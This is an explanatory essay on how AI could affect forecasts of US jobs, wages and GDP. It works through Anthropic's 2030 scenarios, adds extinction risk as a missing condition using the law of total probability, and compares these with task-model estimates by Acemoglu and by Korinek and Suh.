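# Whether jobs and income forecasts stay meaningful if AI transforms the economy

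## What does it mean for a jobs or income forecast to lose its meaning?

Governments, firms and households use forecasts of employment, wages and national income to set taxes, plan hiring and choose what to study. In recent years, banks, consultancies and academic economists have also forecast the effects of artificial intelligence. Some of these forecasts cover transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Published forecasts range from a rise in output that would barely show in the national accounts to growth of 15 percent a year with nearly one in five knowledge workers unemployed. Some of the people who build the technology think it may kill everyone. The possibility that they are right raises the question of how useful an unemployment forecast for 2030 is, and to whom.

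That question reached a wide public over two days in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios) quoted his estimate of the risk: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that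 Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

The number is one person's minimum estimate of the risk of extinction within ten years, and it excludes lesser disasters. Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors.

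The next day Anthropic published an economic model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) follow the US economy to the start of 2030 in three scenarios, modest, substantial and extreme, and arrive at unemployment rates of 3.9, 4.6 and 11.9 percent. The scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", they write. They list catastrophic risks first among the forces they omit, and say that any of these forces could be important in any of the scenarios. The disclaimer on Anthropic's public interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*, also lists "possible catastrophic risks" among the omissions, along with policy responses, business cycles and financial disruption.

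*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and some reporters covered the two announcements together. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* added "Leaves Off the 'Everybody Dies' Outcome". Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* was drier. It mentioned the missing catastrophic risks in one sentence and reminded readers of the previous night's warning in brackets.

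Many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder, or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article adds that inside a laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Others rejected the premise, including the writer Cal Newport, who argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI at all. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made fun of the lawyers who would have to draft the end of civilisation as a risk factor for investors.

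Six weeks later the lawyers did so in Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October, which warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors of every kind, including the loss of key staff, in the 335-page filing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing still mentioned existential risk only briefly and that the company was playing down the danger.

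Hubinger's figure is compatible with the economists' figures. A person can believe both that AI has more than a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone by 2036 and that, if it has not done so by 2030, unemployment will be 4.6 percent that year. It is less clear how anyone can use the 4.6 percent forecast, which depends partly on exactly what such numbers measure.

### The quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, a little over $30 trillion for the United States. Employment is the number of people with a job. The participation rate is the fraction of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the unemployment rate is the fraction of that group who are looking. If 60 out of 100 adults work and 3 are looking, participation is 63 percent and unemployment is 3 in 63, or 4.8 percent. If those three stop looking, unemployment falls to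 zero although nobody has found work. The fall in participation to 60 percent shows that they stopped looking rather than found jobs.

The real wage is pay adjusted for prices, so it measures what an hour of work buys. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery with the same bakers and ovens turns out a tenth more bread, its total factor productivity has risen by a tenth. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues start it at 60 percent, whereas Axios reported a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Presumably the two figures cover different parts of the economy or treat the self-employed differently. The substantial scenario ends with a labour share of 56 percent, and a reader who compared that with the Axios figure would wrongly think workers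 had already lost more than they do in the scenario.

The jobs and income measures that economists forecast are stand-ins for people's welfare. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda for economists by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists productivity, output growth, wages, job numbers, labour force participation and labour's share of income among the indicators to watch. It also notes that the final aim is welfare, which depends partly on things that have no market price, such as health and a sense of meaning.

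### Forecast, scenario, conditional forecast

A forecast is a statement of what to expect, with a probability or a range. For a woman who commutes home to an island by the evening ferry, one forecast is "There is an 81 percent chance she will be home by eight." A scenario describes a course of events and its consequences, and may leave open how likely that course is. An example is "Suppose the ferry does not sail; she would take the bus round by the bridge and get in at about eleven." A conditional forecast is a forecast that assumes a stated condition holds, such as "If the ferry sails, there is a 90 percent chance she will be home by eight."

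Anthropic's economists published scenarios without saying which outcome is more likely. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reported this correctly, while Gizmodo's headline said they had built a model "to Predict" the economy. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, defended the choice to Axios, saying that scenarios are for planning and that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". That is a good reason for publishing scenarios, but planners still have to decide how seriously to take each one. A finance ministry that prepares equally for unemployment of 3.9 percent and 11.9 percent has in effect assigned probabilities to them.

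### Three ways to fail

People who call a forecast of jobs or pay meaningless may be making any of three complaints, and answering one does not answer the others.

The forecast may be too uncertain to guide anyone. "We are driving in the fog," the economist Anton Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, when he and more than 200 others, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. Korinek and colleagues write that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude". Their extreme scenario has growth of 15 percent a year by 2030, but the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth within the decade, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

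A wide range can still be useful if the best decision is the same across all of it. An official deciding how much money an unemployment insurance fund should hold gets little help from a forecast that unemployment will be between 4 and 12 percent. A school-leaver choosing between bookkeeping and electrical work gets more help, because pay does better outside knowledge work than within it in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. That guidance only extends to 2030, though, about when an apprenticeship would end, and the model doesn't include rapid advances in robotics. When a range is too wide to settle a decision, the remedy is either measurement that narrows it or a choice that turns out tolerably anywhere in it.

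A forecast may also rest on a condition that nobody has stated. Someone who promises "she'll be home by eight" without thinking about the ferry has unknowingly made a conditional forecast, and better data on how fast she walks from the pier won't fix that. The forecaster needs to write the condition next to the number and, the harder part, say how likely it is to hold. Anthropic stated its condition but not how likely it was to hold. Conditions also get lost when others repeat the numbers. NPR told its audience that in the extreme case nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, but did not mention that the model leaves out catastrophe.

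The remaining complaint is that the statistic being forecast no longer means what it did. People watch the unemployment rate because someone without a job today is usually short of money. If AI did most of the work and people lived on dividends or public payments, many would stop looking for jobs and, like the three adults in the example above, would not be counted as unemployed. The rate might then be zero whether most people were comfortable or destitute. GDP can change meaning in a similar way. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it ends up about a third higher than it would have been without AI while workers' total income hardly moves, so GDP per head stops being a rough guide to how a family living on wages is doing. A forecaster could get all these figures right and still leave that family misinformed. The remedy is to forecast something else, such as what households can spend from all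 sources after taxes and transfers.

Extinction risk could be an instance of any of these, but it fits best as a missing condition, because every figure for 2030 depends on people surviving until then. The risk does not widen the range of unemployment rates, since a world without people has no unemployment rate. It also does not change what the rate means in futures where people are alive to look for work.

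### Catastrophe as one of the terms

Probability theory has a standard rule for putting such conditions back, the law of total probability. In words, the chance of an outcome is the sum, over all scenarios, of its chance in each scenario times that scenario's chance. In symbols, for an outcome $U$ and scenarios $S_1, \dots, S_n$:

$$P(U) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(U \mid S_i)\,P(S_i)$$

where $P(U \mid S_i)$ is the chance of $U$ if scenario $S_i$ comes about. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. The commuter's 81 percent comes from this rule. If the ferry sails nine evenings in ten, and she is never home by eight when it does not, then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.81.

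Let $U$ be "US unemployment is above 10 percent at the start of 2030". Anthropic's three labels can serve as scenarios if each stands for all the futures that resemble it. They leave out catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, so the list needs it as a fourth scenario. Every percentage in the table is invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The 5 percent is not Hubinger's figure, which covers the period to 2036.

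| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of unemployment above 10% in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Substantial | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Extreme | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 14% |

The 80 percent is below 100 because the extreme scenario does not guarantee mass unemployment. Korinek and colleagues get an unemployment rate of 3.1 percent in that scenario if wages fall freely. The zero in the last row is based on the assumption that catastrophe means extinction, which would leave no labour force. If people instead survived but lost control of the future, some might still have jobs, and no labour-market model gives the number that row would then need.

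So the chance of mass unemployment is 14 percent. A forecast conditional on survival covers only the 95 percent of futures without a catastrophe, so the chance becomes 14 divided by 0.95, or 14.7 percent. The two figures are close, which might suggest that the catastrophe row hardly matters to someone interested only in jobs.

That would be premature, because the catastrophe row is probably not independent of the others. According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would likely require recursively self-improving AI, the process Hubinger fears. A forecaster who had never considered catastrophe might therefore have put those 5 points on the extreme scenario, raising it to 20 percent and the total chance of mass unemployment to 18 percent. Correcting the omission lowers that total to 14 percent, which an employment ministry that saw only the total would mistake for good news.

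The gap is harder to overlook in averages. The extinction row in the table has no unemployment rate, so weighting Anthropic's other three rates by their chances gives an expected rate of 5.4 percent only after dividing by 95 percent again. Any expected unemployment rate for 2030 is conditional on there still being a labour force, whether or not its publisher says so.

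## How do economists model jobs and pay when AI does part of the work?

Many estimates of AI's effect on jobs and pay rest on a task model, in which the economy's output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The version that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic's three scenarios is a convenient example because they print every equation and input. They add a labour market in which people who lose a job have to search for another, so one set of assumptions about AI yields figures for output, pay and unemployment.

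### Tasks and who does them

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one performance of it, such as one contract review. AI spreads instance by instance, so one law firm can use AI to review its contracts while another still pays an associate to read them. Anthropic explains the idea to the public using the example of a nurse. AI cannot bathe her patients, but it can help her draft discharge instructions. It may also chart vital signs without her and give her new work, such as checking how well an AI triages incoming patients.

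The instances combine into total output $Y$ as follows:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \omega_i^{1/\sigma}\, y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $y_i$ is the quantity of instance $i$, $\omega_i$ is its share of spending before AI, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily the economy replaces one task with another when relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues set $\sigma$ at 0.5. Below one, the economy needs the tasks together: a hospital that writes discharge letters ten times faster still needs someone to change the dressings. At 0.5, a 10 percent fall in a task's price raises demand for it by only about 5 percent, so total spending on it goes down. The value traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates run from below one to above one.

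For each instance, a firm compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine and pays the lower one:

$$c_i = \min\left\{\frac{w}{A\,\alpha_{L,i}},\ \frac{r}{\alpha_{K,i}}\right\}$$

Here $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the rental price of capital, or the cost of using a machine for a year. The two $\alpha$ terms measure how much of the task a worker and a unit of capital can each do, and $A$ is the stock of ideas, which makes workers better at every task. If an associate costs $60 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, each review costs $30, so a firm would instead use software that does it for $29.

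Five inputs then describe AI.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects ($m$) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of those tasks' instances done with AI ($d$) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance, in logs ($a$) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone ($\psi$) | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
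| New human tasks per automated task ($\rho$) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The gain is a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means that the work costs 36 percent less with AI, or that the same money buys 57 percent more of it.

The mid-2026 figures for reach and diffusion are based partly on measurements. The 14 percent comes from data on which job tasks people use Claude for. For the 10 percent, Korinek and colleagues started with a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, then scaled that figure down because those firms use AI for few of their tasks. The 2030 figures are assumptions. The modest scenario assumes one new task for every two automated, which roughly matches the American record from 1987 to 2017. In the four decades before that, new tasks about kept pace with automated ones. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which would be a break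 with both periods.

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI performs, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 4, 12 or 30 percent at the start of 2030, depending on the scenario. Even in the modest scenario, that share nearly triples in three and a half years.

### The productivity formula

The productivity gain follows from Hulten's theorem, a result of 1978. If the cost of one activity falls a little, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that fall multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. Workers receive 60 percent of income, so tasks that make up a fraction $m$ of the wage bill account for $0.6m$ of all costs. AI performs a fraction $d$ of their instances and lowers the cost of each by $a$. With $s_L$ for the labour share, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by

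$$\Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent. Of each dollar of output, 60 cents pays for labour. AI can affect 18 cents' worth of that labour, and firms use it on 7.2 cents' worth. The formula treats the log gain of 0.45 as a 45 percent saving, which comes to 3.2 cents. The exact solution is 2.9 percent. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 14.4 percent and the full simulation gives 13.4 percent.

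Because the inputs multiply, a very capable AI that few firms use adds very little. Korinek made this point to NPR, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he expects the technology to improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

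The formula does not include the share of work that AI does alone. An AI that makes a paralegal 57 percent more productive adds as much to productivity as one that replaces her at the same saving, but the two differ in who gets the money.

GDP rises by more than productivity does because businesses also build more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so this adds about 5 percent to output on top of the 3 percent from productivity, and GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher.

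### Why wages lag behind

Everything the economy produces goes to somebody, either as pay or as income from capital. The productivity gain must therefore show up in the wage, in the rental price of capital, or in both:

$$0.6\,\Delta \ln w + 0.4\,\Delta \ln r \approx \Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP}$$

If the rental price doesn't change, workers get the whole gain and the wage rises by 0.032 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.054, about 5.5 percent. Standard models predict this in the long run, because when machines become more profitable, businesses keep building them until the return falls back to normal. Machines are then plentiful, and workers are the scarce input.

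A few years is too short for that. In the substantial scenario, businesses would want about 17 percent more capital at the old rental price, mostly because automated tasks use computers instead of workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. The higher price also reduces demand, and supply equals demand when the rental price is 4.6 percent above its old level. Owners of capital then receive 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018, more than half of the productivity gain, and the wage rises by 1.9 percent instead of 5.5 percent.

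Wages fall if capital owners gain more than the economy as a whole. Suppose software does a $100 job for $99. The economy saves $1, but the worker loses $100 and the firm spends $99 on capital. If many firms do this at once while capital is scarce, the price of capital rises by more than the savings can cover, and the difference comes out of wages. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Wages are less likely to fall if the saving per task is larger or if capital expands quickly. In the substantial scenario, the approximate formula puts the turning point at about a 1.3 percent increase in capital for each 1 percent rise in its price. If capital increases by less than that, the average worker earns less than she would have without AI.

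Nobody knows how strongly the supply of capital would respond. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 3, half of a long-run estimate by Ben Moll and two co-authors. They acknowledge that this is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that much of the new capital is computing hardware, which is financed on a world market and built in a year or two. The chosen value strongly affects the wage forecast. With the AI of the extreme scenario held fixed, the average wage in 2030 is 9.2 percent lower than without AI if the response is 1, 9.7 percent higher if it is 3, and 30.1 percent higher if capital is available without limit at the old price. Moving from the substantial scenario to the extreme one changes the average wage by less than 8 points. Forecasters of average pay may therefore learn more from how fast data centres are built than from the next model release.

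### Where unemployment comes from

In the model so far, everyone has a job and earns the same wage. To model unemployment, Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The first is knowledge workers, who hold 62 percent of jobs and work in management, professional, sales and office roles. The second is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. AI affects only the first group's tasks.

AI reduces firms' demand for knowledge workers in two ways. It automates some of their tasks, and it reduces the labour needed each time they do a task it only helps with. That work becomes cheaper, but because the elasticity is 0.5, demand for it grows only half as much as needed to keep them all employed. Demand for other workers rises with output, because the economy needs their work and knowledge work together. If architects finish designs sooner and permits come through faster, more building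 projects go ahead and contractors need more builders.

This would cause no extra unemployment if pay adjusted at once and people could change occupation overnight, but both take time. Knowledge workers' pay falls slowly. In a year, it closes only half of the gap to the level that would keep them all employed. Until pay reaches that level, firms employ fewer knowledge workers. They don't replace those who quit, and they lay off others if they need to cut further.

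The other friction is the search for new work. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switch between the two groups of occupations. To match that, Korinek and colleagues assume that a month of searching in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as a month of searching in one's own. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because managers and professionals switch less than sales and office staff and because switching should be harder when many people try at once. Expanding employers also advertise only some of the jobs they want to add each month. Unemployment rises by the number of people who have lost jobs in knowledge work and have not yet found one in the other occupations.

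The assumption about how easily pay can fall determines how much of the harm to workers is unemployment and how much is lower pay. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of knowledge workers are unemployed in 2030 and their wage is 11.5 percent lower than without AI. If their pay could fall freely, only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but the wage would be 42.2 percent lower. If pay hardly adjusted, 24 percent would be unemployed and the wage would be 2.8 percent higher. The evidence on how pay adjusts is mixed, because employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely. Low unemployment in 2030 could therefore come with the largest fall in pay, so a union official needs both forecasts.

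In the model, the labour force also grows at the same rate with or without AI, so nobody gives up looking for work. In a real economy, some displaced workers would stop looking, and part of the job loss would show up as lower labour force participation rather than higher unemployment.

### The three scenarios in 2030

The inputs produce the following results for the start of 2030. "Above" and "below" refer to the same economy without AI.

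| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | 1.6% above | 8.3% above | 32.4% above |
| GDP growth over the last 12 months | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wage, knowledge workers | – | 0.4% above | 0.3% below | 11.5% below |
| Wage, all other workers | – | 1.1% above | 5.9% above | 33.6% above |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | – | 0.6% above | 1.4% above | 0.5% above |
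| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The comparison with an economy without AI is easy to misread. Anthropic tells the public that knowledge workers' wages are "essentially flat" in the substantial scenario, but this means flat relative to the economy without AI, where wages grow by 1.67 percent a year. A knowledge worker who keeps her job would be earning 5 or 6 percent more after inflation than in mid-2026. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage would want that figure but would have to calculate it herself.

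The 15.4 percent growth rate also needs care, because it covers only the last twelve months of the scenario. GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40 percent from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to think about levels before growth rates. An economy that grew at 16.6 percent a year would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30, and few people who predict such growth seem to have that in mind. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That is close to the 5.4 percent of the substantial scenario, so their disagreement is with the extreme one. Moll has bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15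 percent in every year through 2033.

Total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario because the labour share falls from 0.60 to about 0.45 while GDP grows by a factor of 1.32, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60. All of the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. The economist Alex Tabarrok welcomed the result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), saying it was the central point of a paper of his own, that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income.

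Total labour income need not fall, but the result depends on how fast capital expands. The same multiplication, applied to the other cases that Korinek and colleagues report, puts labour income about 17 percent lower if the capital response is 1 and about 17 percent higher if capital is unlimited. In the case where gains and losses nearly cancel, knowledge workers' combined pay falls by 31 percent, counting the unemployed at zero, and everyone else's combined pay rises by nearly the same amount of money.

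The economy's gain is almost three times what knowledge workers lose. Restoring their income would take a transfer worth some 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. That seems manageable for so rich a country, but Korinek and colleagues also model a case in which compensation would not be. AI's reach, diffusion and gain per task are the same as in the substantial scenario, but AI does 90 percent of its work alone, no new tasks appear, changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and capital grows more slowly. GDP still ends up 7.2 percent higher, but total labour income falls, and compensating knowledge workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. A finance minister should worry about this case at least as much as the extreme scenario, because there would be far less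 money for compensation.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much smaller

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize that year, did the same kind of multiplication and got a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula the same year and got 6.8 percent. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from MIT's Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and work, shows their inputs alongside those of Korinek and colleagues.

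| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating, or done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task (scenarios in logs) | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
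| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The definitions differ a little between columns, but Acemoglu's inputs are almost the same as those of the modest scenario, where a log gain of 0.30 is a saving of 26 percent. In the extreme scenario, the first three inputs are each 2.5 to 3 times his and the labour share is a tenth higher, which together make the result nearly 22 times as large. Moderate disagreements about what AI can do, how much firms will use it and how much it saves therefore produce very different forecasts. The labour share hardly matters, so an argument over Acemoglu's estimate is worth having only if it is about the other three inputs.

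Those three are now out of date. Acemoglu calculated what the AI of 2024 would be worth once firms had adopted it wherever it was profitable, and he may well have been right about that AI. His calculation works as a forecast for 2034 only if AI's reach and savings stay about where they were. The mid-2026 starting values used by Korinek and colleagues, with the smallest of their gains, already imply 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25 percent. That would be more than a third of his ten-year total after about two years, with AI doing only 1.4 percent of the work.

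Acemoglu has not changed his mind much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu still expects productivity gains of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks in the near term and GDP rising by 1 or 1.5 percent. He argues that automation is profitable only where machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out the savings. This is a serious argument for why diffusion and the saving per task might both be lower than AI developers expect, but it does not explain why they should stay at their 2024 values.

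Updating the inputs can also produce an overestimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran Acemoglu's calculation with larger gains, measured in experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks and then extrapolated ten years ahead. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent over a decade. This calculation omits Acemoglu's 23 percent for the share of tasks worth automating, which would reduce the result to 4.6 percent. The gain is also too large to be a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. If it means that a worker produces 175 percent more, the saving is 64 percent, or about 1.0 in logs, and the result falls to around 2.6 percent. That is still four times Acemoglu's figure, with only one input changed.

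### What the model leaves out

GDP in the model depends only on what the economy can produce. As Nolan pointed out, it doesn't account for whether anyone can afford the output. When laid-off workers spend less, firms sell less and lay off more people, but Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. In the extreme scenario, where about one worker in eight is unemployed, including it would probably make output lower and unemployment higher than in the table. The model also leaves out spending on data centres, which has the opposite effect for now.

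According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together: buyers for the output, fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and automated research that speeds up technological progress. The spending condition depends on the elasticity of substitution. If people spend what they save on cheaper legal advice at restaurants and care homes, the parts of the economy that AI has not reached come to dominate GDP and hold its growth down. The task model includes this effect by setting the elasticity to 0.5, but it leaves out cyber incidents and is deliberately cautious about research.

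The model also doesn't track individual workers. In the model, a laid-off paralegal who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from her first day, which in the extreme scenario is a third higher than it would have been without AI. Studies find that displaced workers earn 10 to 20 percent less when they find new work, with the losses falling mostly on those who change occupation. Some of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. If AI takes over the routine part of a job, the remaining work may be more skilled and better paid, but pay can fall if AI takes over the expert part. The model can't distinguish between these cases because it assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage.

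The modelling leaves out politics. The transfer of 9 percent of GDP is a calculation of what would be possible, and Korinek and colleagues note that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change. Governments might also tax AI, restrict it or subsidise retraining long before 2030, and any of these would change the inputs as well as the results.

The model's treatment of research looks odd next to the debate about self-improving AI, because new ideas in the model do not make AI any better. Research spending is a share of GDP, so a GDP that is 5 percent higher funds at most 5 percent more research, which raises productivity growth from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower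 bound. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

Someone who expects recursive self-improvement therefore has to represent it by entering a larger gain per task and a wider range of affected tasks. The model will then predict a richer country with more displaced office workers. It cannot predict a catastrophe, because in its equations a more powerful AI can do harm only through wages, layoffs and the division of income.

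The model's biggest limitation, on its own terms, is that it leaves out robots. Korinek and colleagues allow AI to affect only knowledge work, which caps its reach at 62 percent of all tasks however good it becomes, and they stop at 2030 largely because they do not model rapid advances in robotics. The 33.6 percent rise in the pay of electricians, cooks and builders depends on this omission. Their labour becomes valuable because machines cannot yet do their part of production, and capable robots would put them in the same position as knowledge workers.

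## What happens to wages in models where AI can do all the work?

Anthropic's scenarios end in 2030, and in them machines never take over the work of cooks and builders. Other economists have dropped both limits and asked what people would earn alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all paid work. Their answers range from wages that rise forever to wages too low to buy food. The models share most of their equations but differ on whether machines remain unable to do some work that the economy needs, and on whether production depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land.

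### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity. They suggest measuring it by compute, the hardware and running time a machine needs to do the task. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes far more compute than adding up a column of figures. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises as computing improves, and only people can do the tasks above it. As in Anthropic's model, the tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

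Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the stock of capital and $L$ the number of workers. As long as labour is scarce, output is

$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

where $A$ is the general level of productivity. Korinek and Suh start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker. Capital spreads over the automated tasks and people spread over the rest, which leaves about three times as much capital on each automated task as there is labour on each human one. Human work is therefore what holds output back, and it pays well. On these numbers a worker earns 1.40 and a unit of capital earns 0.16.

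Automating another task raises output because capital is plentiful, but it also crowds the workers who did that task into the remaining ones. Wages rise at first because the gain in output outweighs the crowding, then fall once the crowding has the larger effect. At the model's starting values, wages are already just past their peak, so further automation would lower them immediately if the capital stock stayed fixed. Once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital. An extra worker is then worth as much as an extra machine, and the wage is $A$, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5. This is 64 percent below the starting wage, even though machines still can't do 18 percent of tasks.

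More capital prevents this, because it makes people scarce again. The long-run result depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital growth. With Korinek and Sush's values, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If automation removes a fixed 9 percent or less of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so workers gain from faster automation. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still rise, but faster automation slows their growth, and the labour share tends to zero. (The paper gives the limit as one, which must be a slip, since pay is growing more slowly than output.) Above 18 percent, wages fall to 0.5 and stay there.

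The 18 percent figure looks high. If capital could grow by only 5 percent a year, the same formulas would put the collapse at 5 percent.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. Their 5- and 20-year timelines for AGI come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range in May 2023.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise by about 2% a year | Grows by about 2% a year |
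| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, with a long tail of hard ones left | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Grows throughout |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete | Growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | The same growth, reached sooner |

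The rows differ in the supply of difficult tasks. If human work has no upper limit of complexity and, as Korinek and Suh put it in another version of their abstract, automation goes slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, because a brain can only do so much computing, machines reach it and wages collapse however much people save. The bout of automation is hard to plan for because its effect on workers' pay would look much like that of AGI for several years. Someone who lost her job at 58 would not benefit from the recovery.

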